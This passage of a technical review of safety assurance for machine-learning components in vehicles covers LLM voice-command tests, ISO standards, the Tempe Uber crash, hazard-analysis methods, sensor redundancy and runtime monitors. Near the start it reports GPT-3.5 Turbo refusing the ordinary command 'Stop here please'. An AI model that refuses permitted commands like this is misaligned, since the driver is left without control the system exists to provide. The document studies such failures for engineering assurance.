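| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 126 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 145 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model alone) | 105 s | 2.9 km |

Speech recognition alone took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average, so the system would be too slow for an urgent command even if the model answered instantly. Feakins and colleagues tested one model that reasons at length before answering and abandoned an attempt with another, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that such models are entirely unsuitable for cars. The delay may matter little for a request such as finding a parking space. The longest times are still a serious problem for a safety argument, because a buyer who uses a model over the internet would have to assume a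 maximum response time that the supplier may never have promised.

When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo returned a refusal, while the other three models selected a stop. In another run, the speech recogniser returned empty text for a command to slow down and move right, and Claude Opus 4.5 selected a lane change to the left. This broke the assumption that the recogniser would pass on the driver's command, and a one-line check for empty text would have detected the problem.

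The models agreed with a simple keyword rule on 57% to 70% of commands, but agreement does not measure correctness. For "Please speed up", for example, the rule and all four models wrongly selected a change to the left lane. Feakins and colleagues claim only that such failures exist, and 30 commands per model are too few to show how common they are.

Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a failure of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as behaviour in line with human values and with what people intend the system to do. They find that the document covers alignment in only a few short sections. It suggests adversarial tests, robustness tests, an ethical framework, written values and reward modelling, which adjusts a model with human feedback. Reward modelling is expensive and mostly in the hands of the model's original developer. Written values are usually instructions in the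 model's prompt, which Feakins and colleagues regard as untested in safety-critical use. Their own safety argument has gaps at the same points. For example, it leaves open how a runtime monitor for misaligned answers would work.

A car maker hardly needs a theory of human values to specify how a car should refuse a command. Testers can check a requirement such as "Every command to stop shall produce a stop or a spoken reason within one second." Commands are harder to assess when nobody has specified the right response. When the driver said "The front vehicle is weird", three models changed lanes and one adjusted the speed, and an assessor has no basis for calling either response wrong.

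Suppliers also replace general-purpose models often, sometimes within months. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes explicit contracts so that engineers need to re-establish only the contracts and evidence that a replacement affects. This would save a great deal of work, but it works only if the contracts cover every behaviour the vehicle relies on. A new model could satisfy a contract that covered response time and lane changes but not refusals, even if it refused commands to stop. Until such contracts have proved complete in practice, it seems safer to fix the model version in the purchase agreement and repeat the whole vehicle-level test whenever the version changes.

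## Analysing failures and insufficiencies

A detector can miss a cyclist even when every assumption in its contract holds. Engineers then need to know what kind of failure they are dealing with, because the four main kinds have different origins and fall under different standards:

| Kind | Minibus example | How engineers recognise it | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A worn cable freezes the camera image | One bus behaves differently from identical buses | ISO 26262 |
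| Software error | The resizing code swaps height and width | The code departs from its design | ISO 26262 |
| Specification insufficiency | The requirements cover bicycles but not electric scooters | The detector meets its requirements and the bus is still dangerous | ISO 21448 |
| Performance insufficiency | The requirements cover rainy nights, but the detector misses cyclists then | Nothing has broken, but the detector falls short of its requirements | ISO 21448 |

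The last two kinds overlap in a learned component. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, also see training data as a form of specification, so they count gaps in it as specification insufficiencies. If the training data has no images of cyclists on rainy nights, they would class a failure to detect one in those conditions as a specification insufficiency, while the table classes it as a performance insufficiency. The label matters little as long as the record includes both the written requirement and the missing images.

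A component can also look harmless under one standard but not the other. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hands-off driving feature meant only for motorways. A perception component places the car on the motorway when it is on a similar road alongside, so the car offers the feature and the driver lets go of the wheel. Under ISO 26262, the engineers at Qualcomm rated this "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is enough, because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability meant that the remaining risk had to be examined more closely. The engineers assumed this risk was too high and did not calculate it. The example is still a good reason to carry out the ISO 21448 analysis even when the ISO 26262 rating is QM.

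### From root cause to harm

For the minibus, a complete causal chain could look like this:

1. Root cause: the camera crew never filmed in the rain at night.
2. Insufficiency: the model confuses bicycle lamps with reflections on wet tarmac.
3. Triggering condition: a cyclist with a bright lamp approaches on a rainy night.
4. Wrong output: the detector reports "no cyclist".
5. System failure: the door controller opens the door.
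6. Hazard: the door is open in the cyclist's path.
7. Harm: the cyclist hits it.

The triggering condition causes no harm by itself, since a better detector would handle the reflections. The insufficiency can go unnoticed for years in a dry city. Even after a wrong output, a second sensor may keep the door shut, or the cyclist may brake in time.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, by Simon Burton of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, adapts this kind of chain from research on dependable computing. It defines a safety-related failure as a wrong model output that later processing does not correct well enough to prevent an unsafe action.

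Burton and Herd extend the chain backwards from insufficiencies to complexity. City streets are complex, "cyclist" is a vague concept, and a large network is hard to predict. Developers are therefore uncertain about what the detector will encounter, whether their data represent it, and what the model will do with a new image. Uncertainty about the environment and the task mainly leads to specification insufficiencies, and uncertainty about the model to performance insufficiencies. The two papers together suggest different evidence for each link:

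| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| From a complex environment and task to a poor specification | A standard vocabulary for operating conditions, known triggering conditions, observations from service |
| From uncertain data to an insufficiency | Coverage of the declared conditions, checks on labels, separate training and test sets |
| From a complex model to poor performance | Reasons for choosing this type of model, tests on the vehicle's own computer |
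| From an insufficiency to a wrong output | Targeted tests of robustness, confidence values and how errors cluster |
| From a wrong output to a system failure | The share of each type of error that later checks catch |
| The whole chain | The measured failure rate of the complete component |

The measured failure rate is the most direct evidence but, like Pai's failure probability, it holds only for a given mix of inputs. Evidence about the separate links helps when the mix on the road is uncertain. If developers know that most misses happen on wet roads at night, they can test in those conditions and estimate how often buses encounter them.

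This works only if the properties they measure predict failures. A model may score well on a robustness test with artificial noise and still miss cyclists in real rain. Burton accepts that developers must argue for this correlation and calls for research to establish it. An assessor can therefore use the causal model to find a link that has no evidence, but not to decide how much evidence is enough.

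### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that was testing Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

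| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
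| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The design also had a specification insufficiency because it "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB report. The software assigned likely goals to the objects it detected, but it did not give pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict that a person would cross there only from their movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

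Another design rule made this worse. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored its earlier positions when predicting its path. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new object.

One passage of the report implies that the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. The later analysis treats the classification and the missing goal as separate limitations, which fits the description of the software better. If they were separate, adding a goal of crossing the road would probably not have been enough, because it would have applied only to objects classified as pedestrians. Keeping a record of her earlier positions might have helped more. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, the car was about 48 metres away. At its speed and within the software's braking limits, it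 needed about 42 metres to stop.

Uber's staff knew about this triggering condition. Test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Nobody had made this knowledge a software requirement. Uber later changed both rules.

NTSB did not name the software as the probable cause. It gave that as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds. NTSB also listed several contributing factors:

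- Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and did too little about their growing complacency. NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.
- The pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs, crossed away from a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

Two other design decisions removed possible safeguards. To avoid braking for false alarms, the software suppressed braking for one second after it recognised an emergency. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking system during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

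### Four ways to analyse one detector

Engineers would prefer to find such chains before an accident. Four common methods start from different places:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | A description of each function, a list of guide words and a team of experts | A table of deviations with their causes, consequences and safeguards | Deviations that no guide word brings to mind |
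| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of parts and the ways each can fail | The causes and effects of each failure | Combinations of failures, and harm without any failure |
| Fault tree analysis | One unwanted event | A diagram of the combinations that cause it, often with probabilities | Causes that nobody drew, and dependence between branches |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Losses to prevent, and a diagram of who or what controls what | Unsafe control actions, explanations for them and safety constraints | How often anything happens, and causes inside a model |

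**HAZOP.** The team applies each guide word to the output of the minibus's cyclist detector:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No report of a nearby cyclist | No training images of rain at night | The door opens in the cyclist's path |
| Less | One report for two cyclists | The nearer cyclist hides the other | The door opens after the first has passed |
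| Late | The report comes after the door starts to move | A crowded kerb slows the computer | The door has to reverse |
| Other than | A parked bicycle counts as a cyclist | Few parked bicycles in the training data | The door stays shut |

HAZOP was first used in chemical plants, among other places, and has no systematic way of adapting its guide words to a new field. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) adds that the results become doubtful if the boundary of the study is unclear or the list of guide words is too long or too short. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) proposes dividing a system with learned parts into levels, analysing each separately and linking the results. It also raises the question of whether ML needs new guide words. The Tempe crash suggests that it does, because a classification that keeps changing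 does not fit "no", "less" or "late" very well. "Unstable" would be a useful addition.

An ordinary FMEA entry might list "missed cyclist" as the failure, "door opens" as the effect and "dirty lens" as the cause. To adapt the method to learned components, Burton adds the insufficiency that connects the cause to the error. In an example on pedestrian detection, one type of false alarm occurs because the model has learned a coincidental pattern in its training data. Other causes in the same table, such as "underspecification", are so broad that an engineer would have to make them much more specific before acting on them.

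FMEA also starts from failures, but a correct output can be dangerous too. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) therefore sorts hazardous outputs by whether they were accurate and whether developers could have expected them. In one example, a lane detector accurately locates old markings that roadworks have made obsolete, and the car leaves its lane. In another, a drone has learned to avoid collisions by banking left. This usually works, but in a head-on encounter the rules of the air require both aircraft to turn right.

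The minibus has a similar problem. Suppose its detector has to report cyclists within 10 metres, and an electric bike is 12 metres away and approaching at 36 km/h. The detector correctly reports no cyclist within 10 metres, but the bike will reach the door in 1.2 seconds. An FMEA that compares the detector only with its requirements would miss this problem, because the requirement itself is wrong. Smith and colleagues intend their categories for use alongside FMEA.

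In the fault tree, the unwanted event is the door opening in front of a cyclist. For this to happen, a cyclist must be approaching and the door must open, either because the detector misses the cyclist or because the controller does not act on the detector's report. A wrong output from a working model counts as a cause, as it does in the tree for the aircraft braking system.

They can also split the misses by triggering condition. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of cyclists approach on rainy nights, and that the detector misses 10% of these cyclists and 0.02% of all others. Rainy nights then contribute 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 to the probability of a miss, and all other conditions contribute about 0.0002, so rainy nights account for roughly nine in ten misses.

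If rain could also obscure a second camera, the fault tree needs linked probabilities, as in the Bayesian networks that BMW's engineers use. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes such networks as a complement to other analyses under ISO 21448. Analysts can also use the methods in sequence, as Dong and colleagues do when they identify hazards with HAZOP before drawing their fault tree.

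STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, which can occur even when every part works as designed. *RL-STPA* (2026) sets out five steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, explain how they could arise, and derive safety requirements.

On the minibus, the door controller opens the door based on information from the detector. Opening it in front of a cyclist is unsafe, but so is keeping it shut when the bus fills with smoke. An FMEA of the detector alone would probably list a false alarm as a delay. STPA makes it easier to see that false alarms could trap passengers, which leads to a new constraint that people must always be able to open the door from inside. The driver is also part of the control structure, so the team has to consider what happens when a driver stops checking the mirror because the door usually waits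 for cyclists.

In ordinary STPA, a learned model is a single box in the diagram. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, propose DeepSTPA, which adds the development process, including data collection and training, to the control structure. It also models the functions of individual network layers to look for root causes. They compared it with ordinary STPA on an automatic emergency braking system. The development process seems easier to use in the analysis than the layer models, because a data manager can take responsibility for filming rainy nights, whereas it is often unclear what a single network layer does. *RL-STPA* covers reinforcement learning, where engineers have to reinterpret the five steps because the controller's behaviour is learned.

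### Looking for unknown triggering conditions

All four methods rely on people to think of scenarios such as the rainy night. ISO 21448 classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, and aims to leave as few unknown hazardous ones as possible. Developers look for these in three main ways.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a scenario search in which AI generates unusual scenarios as structured text and a simulator runs them. A scenario counts as a triggering condition if the automated system breaks a safety limit at any point in the run, and others can repeat the run from its log. Because the simulation uses symbolic positions instead of detailed images, it can reveal an awkward arrangement of obstacles but not a reflection that causes errors in camera perception.

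Field data contain conditions that nobody thought to simulate. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes labelling fleet recordings by driving behaviour, using 21 categories, and by operating conditions. Developers could then see which combinations their vehicles have never encountered, although the paper leaves this application to future work. Missed detections are also hard to find, because a detector doesn't log a cyclist it misses. Finding the miss takes a second sensor, a report from the driver or a person who checks a sample of the recordings.

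Expert review can find problems before any vehicle is on the road. It works best when it includes people who see the system in use, as Uber's test operators did. But experts who share a background may miss the same problems, and a list of known problems can lead them to look for similar ones.

A search that finds no triggering conditions is weak evidence that none exist, partly because rare conditions can add up. Suppose 1,000 different triggering conditions each occur at one stop in a million. Together they occur at about one stop in 1,000. A trial of 10,000 stops would reveal about ten of them, and fixing all ten would lower the total rate by only 1%.

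In such cases, the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives the approximate chance that the next stop will bring a new condition. It is the number of conditions seen exactly once divided by the number of stops, here 10/10,000, or one in 1,000. If most of the conditions found so far have been seen only once, many more probably remain.

Long experience without an accident has similar limits as evidence. Uber's fleet had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even if every trip had been uneventful, this would establish only, with 95% confidence, that the serious-crash rate was below about 1 in 17,000 trips. Operators could also take over, so a good record would partly reflect their driving. Burton and Herd distinguish this statistical uncertainty from doubt about whether the evidence is complete.

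A developer can at least check how good the search is. Suppose one team knows of 20 triggering conditions and does not tell the search team about them. If the search finds only five of them, its failure to find any new ones is weak evidence that there are none.

### Estimating a battery's charge

The same kinds of analysis apply to components that don't process images. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that uses voltage, current and temperature to estimate an electric car battery's state of charge, which is the remaining charge as a percentage of capacity. State of charge is hard to calculate because a battery's behaviour varies with temperature, age and use.

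An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging. The most severe hazard considered is gas from the battery entering the passenger compartment. Overcharging can also cause thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably.

Skoglund and colleagues treat the network as a sensor and start from the sensor failure modes in ISO 26262: out-of-range readings, constant offsets, readings stuck at a plausible value, and oscillation. They add two concerns specific to AI, that the training data may be poor or unrepresentative and that it may become outdated as operating conditions change.

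The design places a simpler, conventional monitor beside the network. The monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block estimates that could lead to thermal runaway. ISO 26262 applies to the monitor, and ISO/PAS 8800 to the trained network. This division works only if the monitor can intervene in every dangerous failure. Otherwise, some safety requirements still apply to the network. Skoglund and colleagues assign several failure modes to the network, including stuck and oscillating signals.

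Skoglund and colleagues then tested how an existing network, which makes each estimate from 300 successive readings, responds to faulty inputs. They used data from a battery discharging at room temperature. Computers store each reading as 64 binary digits, or bits. In each run, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for the whole discharge and compared the estimates with those from the original data.

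- Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature.
- Faults in the bits that set a number's order of magnitude mattered most.
- The effect depended on the charge level. For example, fixing the 11th bit of the voltage at 1 had a large effect only below about 44% charge.
- Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature readings more than the other inputs but changed the estimates least, so the size of an input error did not predict its effect.

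Much of this pattern arises because the network's inputs are scaled to between 0 and 1. Fixing the 11th bit at 1 leaves 0.8 unchanged but turns 0.4 into 1.6, which a simple range check would catch. Fixing the same bit at 0 turns 0.8 into 0.2, which is still in range, so detecting the error requires comparing the value with earlier readings or another sensor.

The experiment shows that a single stuck bit can seriously distort the estimate, but provides limited evidence about the hazard of overcharging. Skoglund and colleagues measured the size of each change but not its direction, although only estimates that are too low lead to overcharging. They used discharge data, whereas overcharging happens while the battery charges. They also changed the scaled values inside the AI component, so a monitor that reads the raw voltage might not detect the fault. A real sensor that freezes at 3.7 volts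 would affect both the network and the monitor if they share it. Skoglund and colleagues conclude that it is critical for the monitor to detect such input errors, but leave testing the monitor to future work.

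## Linking each failure to mitigation measures

An automated tractor moves trailers around a freight yard. Its camera detector misses people who crouch in low light, for example to fasten a strap under a trailer. Once the developers have found this failure, they have to choose measures against it and record how each measure follows from the failure. ISO/PAS 8800 has a tracing rule for this record. As Hawkins sets it out, every refined AI safety requirement must do one of two things:

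- trace to a safety requirement allocated to the AI system, to an assumption or to a critical scenario
- address, and trace to, a root cause of a functional insufficiency or triggering condition, or a factor that may influence one

For the tractor, "find 95% of people within 12 metres" would trace to an allocated requirement, and "train on at least 3,000 images of crouching people in light below 10 lux" would trace to a cause. Developers must also justify why each refined requirement is reasonable and link their dataset requirements to the AI safety requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues add that the document recommends deriving requirements from insufficiencies found in operation, so a near miss in the yard next winter should lead to a new entry.

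Checking only that every requirement has a reason does not reveal failures that no requirement addresses. A table organised by requirement leaves these failures out. It is safer to give each known failure its own row and then look for rows without a mitigation measure.

### Reporting insufficiencies upward

The detector's developers may be unable to fix the problem themselves. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore requires them to tell the team responsible for the encompassing system if the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them only in part of the input space. They must list the known insufficiencies and the part of the input space each one affects.

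The mitigation measures available to the vehicle's engineers depend on the affected part. If a report states that the detector misses 30% of people who crouch in light below 10 lux, the engineers can consider floodlights, a lower speed at night or a second sensor. An overall recall of 93% would give them little basis for choosing these measures. The more specific report also helps them identify practical restrictions, since the tractor can measure light but cannot predict whether someone will crouch. The same kind of report would be useful for the stop-sign detector that met its target only up to a certain level of haze.

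### Measures and the links they break

Skoglund and colleagues group measures into prevention, detection and control. Each measure interrupts the chain from root cause to harm at a different point:

| Measure | Link it breaks | On the yard tractor | Problem it can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | Root cause to insufficiency | Film people crouching at dusk | The detector learns the five colleagues who posed |
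| Changed training | Root cause to insufficiency | Penalise a missed person more than a false alarm | More unnecessary stops |
| Restricted operating conditions | Insufficiency to wrong output, by avoiding the trigger | No automatic driving below 10 lux | Tired people drive at night instead |
| Redundancy and voting | Wrong output to system failure | A thermal camera can also stop the tractor | Both sensors fail for the same reason |
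| Runtime check with a safe fallback | Wrong output to system failure | Slow to walking pace when the image is too dark | Sudden braking shifts the load |
| Human procedures | System failure to harm | Workers block the lane before they go under a trailer | They skip the step when they are busy |

Measures early in the chain deal only with causes that someone has identified. Later measures also offer some protection against unknown causes. For example, a thermal camera can stop the tractor regardless of whether the main camera missed the person because of posture, dark clothing or a dirty lens. Human procedures can do the same, but the Tempe crash is a reason not to rely on them alone.

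Retraining can change every weight in the model, so a fix for one failure can make another worse. Someone has to repeat the tests for all the other rows, including those that seemed finished.

### A complete row for the yard tractor

The figures in the following row are invented. An "encounter" is any occasion when a person is in or near the tractor's path. The site's limit for this failure is 1 missed person per 10,000 encounters.

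| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tractor drives towards a person in its path |
| Failure | The camera detector reports no person |
| Trigger | Someone crouches in light below 10 lux, in 1 of 500 encounters |
| Cause | Only 40 of 60,000 training images show this, and the model relies on an upright outline |
| Measures | Retrain with 3,000 new images; add a thermal camera; stop if either sensor reports a person |
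| Derived requirements | In this situation, the camera misses at most 10% of people within 12 metres, and both sensors together miss at most 5% |
| Evidence | Camera test on new people and new nights; 208 staged encounters with both sensors running; repeat of all earlier tests |
| Residual risk | At most 1 × 10⁻⁴ missed people per encounter; expected value 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Owner | The tractor's safety manager, who reopens the row if the yard's lighting or working hours change |

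The expected value comes from multiplying the frequency of the situation by the chance of a miss:

| State of the tractor | Calculation | Missed people per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 1/500 × 0.3 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Retrained detector | 1/500 × 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| With a second sensor that misses 5%, independently | 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| With a second sensor that a tenth of camera misses also defeat | 2 × 10⁻⁴ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

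Retraining alone is not enough to meet the limit, and it could do net harm. It prevents 4 × 10⁻⁴ misses per encounter here, but it would add about 5 × 10⁻⁴ if it raised the miss rate for everyone else by 0.05 percentage points.

The last line of the table covers common causes, such as a trailer wheel that hides the person from both sensors. These account for 2 × 10⁻⁵ of the total, so a better thermal camera in the same position would help only a little. Moving the camera to the other side of the tractor might help more.

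The voting rule matters too. If the tractor stopped only when both sensors reported a person, it would miss 14.5% of crouching people, which is worse than the retrained camera alone. Stopping when either one reports a person cuts this to 1.45%, but every false alarm from either sensor then stops the tractor.

### When redundant channels fail together

Independent channels would make testing much cheaper. Suppose a system may fail at most once in a million cases. To show this with 95% confidence, developers need about 3 million cases without a failure. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for n independent channels that fail as a system only if all of them fail. Each channel needs

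N > −ln(α/n) / p^(1/n)

cases without a failure, where p is the permitted failure rate of the system and 1 − α is the confidence. With two channels, each needs only about 3,700 cases. ISO 21448 allows a reduction of this kind "subject to independence considerations", in a passage that *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) reproduces.

Gottschalk and colleagues then measured whether neural networks fail independently. They trained networks on simple image-classification tasks and varied the training data, architecture and starting weights. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.6. If two networks each fail 1% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 means they fail together in about 0.6% of cases, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. Adding the second network therefore removes about 40% of the failures,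 whereas an independent one would remove 99%.

A special training objective reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, to imitate different sensors in a simple way, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to achieve the full reduction in test data. These are small academic tasks, so the value of 0.6 may not carry over to a vehicle. The tractor's figures imply a correlation of only about 0.12. At 0.6, with the same miss rates for each sensor, the residual risk would be about 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, almost the whole budget.

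Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, examined a more realistic task, with images from a driving simulator. They added detectors one at a time and counted the errors that all of them shared, including both missed and false objects. No vote can correct such an error, because none of the detectors has the right answer. They also scored three voting rules by mean average precision:

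| Detectors | Errors shared by all | Score if one report is enough | Score if at least half must agree | Score if all must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 9.6% | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

Nagao and Machida found 9.6% shared errors between the first two detectors. If the errors had been independent, the detectors' error rates would have given at most about 3.4%. The overlap also depended on which detectors were paired. Two versions of YOLO shared 15.6% of errors, while two detectors of different design shared 7.1%.

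Reducing shared errors did not always improve the result. The best single detector scored 0.588, and only the group of four, which required at least half to agree, scored higher. A developer who adds a fifth detector and reports only the drop in shared errors could have made the system worse.

Different kinds of sensor should share fewer errors than different networks behind one camera. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) goes further and argues that some pairs of sensors make completely uncorrelated errors. In bad weather, it argues, cameras miss objects while lidar reports ghosts, which are reflections from particles in the air. This is a fair reason to analyse misses and false alarms separately. But fog also weakens lidar's laser pulses, so both sensors can miss the same distant person.

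Weather is not the only shared cause. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed faults in cameras, lidar and radar and identified three groups for which redundancy may not be enough:

- Software faults corrupt or delay data before the vehicle combines the sensors. A frozen camera may keep sending a perfectly clear picture of an empty yard.
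- Calibration faults shift a sensor's measurements. Each sensor looks healthy, but they place the same person in different positions.
- Combined faults, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, can resemble ordinary clutter and escape detectors designed for single faults.

Possenti and colleagues also released a toolkit with 94 routines that insert faults into recorded data. One routine delays images by up to 0.8 seconds, during which a tractor at 10 km/h travels 2.2 metres. Such tests can show whether a safety mechanism reacts to a fault. The severity settings don't come from measurements of damaged sensors, so Possenti and colleagues advise against treating the results as failure rates. The toolkit handles each sensor's data separately, so testers studying a common cause have to schedule matching faults in both streams.

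### Safety Nets: correcting every error in advance

If a component has few enough possible inputs, developers can find all its errors before release and store the right answers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, apply this idea to neural networks that compress collision-avoidance tables. They use two simplified open-source systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres. The method has five steps:

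1. Start from the full table, which gives the correct advisory at every point on a grid of inputs.
2. Train the networks on the whole table. There is no separate test set because the aim is to memorise the table, not to generalise from it.
3. Run the networks at every grid point and compare their answers with the table.
4. Store the correct advisory for each point where a network is wrong.
5. In flight, round the current state to the nearest grid point and check the stored corrections first. Use the network's answer only if there is no correction.

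| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, however bad the networks are, though worse networks need more corrections. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several of EASA's objectives by construction. For example, EASA asks for a bound on how much worse a model performs on new inputs than on its training data, and theoretical bounds for large networks are usually too loose to be useful. For the combined system, this gap is zero at the grid points because none of them are new inputs.

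This guarantee does not cover states between grid points. The vertical grid points are 25 feet apart when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, but 1,000 feet apart at the largest separations. The original tables interpolate between points, whereas the Safety Net rounds to the nearest one, so the two can give different advice. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for the continuous space to future work. Agreement with the table also does not establish that its advice is safe.

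The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals of 4.76 and 222.83 MiB with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based version of the real system needs, but their own grids are far smaller. Since their system rounds to a grid point and outputs only an advisory, a plain array with one byte per point would do the same job in about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. More compact storage could reduce the vertical Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB, which is still more than half the size of the array.

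The case for using networks therefore depends on the full-size problem, which nobody has tried with this implementation. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of the horizontal system would grow from 53,792 points to about 1.2 billion, and one part of the vertical system from 4 million to about 130 million. They say that their sizes are not estimates for a certified product.

The claim about EASA's objectives applies only to input spaces that developers can meaningfully divide into a grid, such as those made up of a few numbers like altitude and time. The yard tractor's camera falls outside the claim because it can produce far too many different images to check.

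### FAME: checking behaviour against a rule

When developers cannot list every possible input, they can check the component's behaviour while it runs. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a framework for this called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment). Engineers write a safety rule in a logic that can express times and thresholds, and software converts the rule into a small monitor. If the component breaks the rule, the monitor triggers a stop, a switch to a backup, or more cautious operation, such as a lower speed.

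Yang and Wang tested a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The detector had to report any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians.

| Scenarios | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 difficult | The detector broke the rule in 31; the monitor caught 29 of these (93.5%) |
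| 100 ordinary | No false alarms |

The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time. In one scenario, glare stopped the detector from detecting a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor reacted because it had been tracking that person. In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector labelled the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue.

Yang and Wang call these two cases a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the detector must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. This rule works in a simulator, where the true identity of every object is available. On the road, the monitor has only the sensor data and the detector's output, so it would need another source of information to apply the rule.

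The same limit applies to the yard tractor. A monitor that tracks people the camera has already detected can flag when one disappears, but it will miss a crouching worker the camera never detected. For this failure, the thermal camera is a better mitigation than a FAME monitor on the existing camera.

The 93.5% detection rate is based on only 31 failures, so the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per scenario, in which case a vehicle with 500 encounters a day could make up to 18 unnecessary stops. They counted a failure whenever the detector broke the rule, so the detection rate measures how well the monitor enforces that rule, not the share of all dangerous errors it would catch. They also don't report whether the vehicle would have stopped in time after an alarm.

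Yang and Wang suggest that such a monitor, developed to level B, could help a detector support a level D function under ISO 26262. The standard lets engineers split a level D requirement into two independent level B requirements. However, the detector would still have to satisfy level B, so the original problem would remain in a milder form.

### What closes a row

A trace matrix can have an entry in every cell without showing that any measure works. Suppose the tractor's row lists the failure "misses crouching people", the measure "add training data" and the evidence "see dataset report, version 3". Every link leads to a real document, so an automatic check would pass the row. But the dataset report shows only that the team added 3,000 images. It doesn't show whether the tractor now stops for a crouching person.

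*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* uses a matrix of this kind in a safety case, as evidence that developers have systematically tested and logged functional gaps under particular triggering conditions. Such a log is useful, but a logged failure remains unresolved until a later test shows that it no longer occurs.

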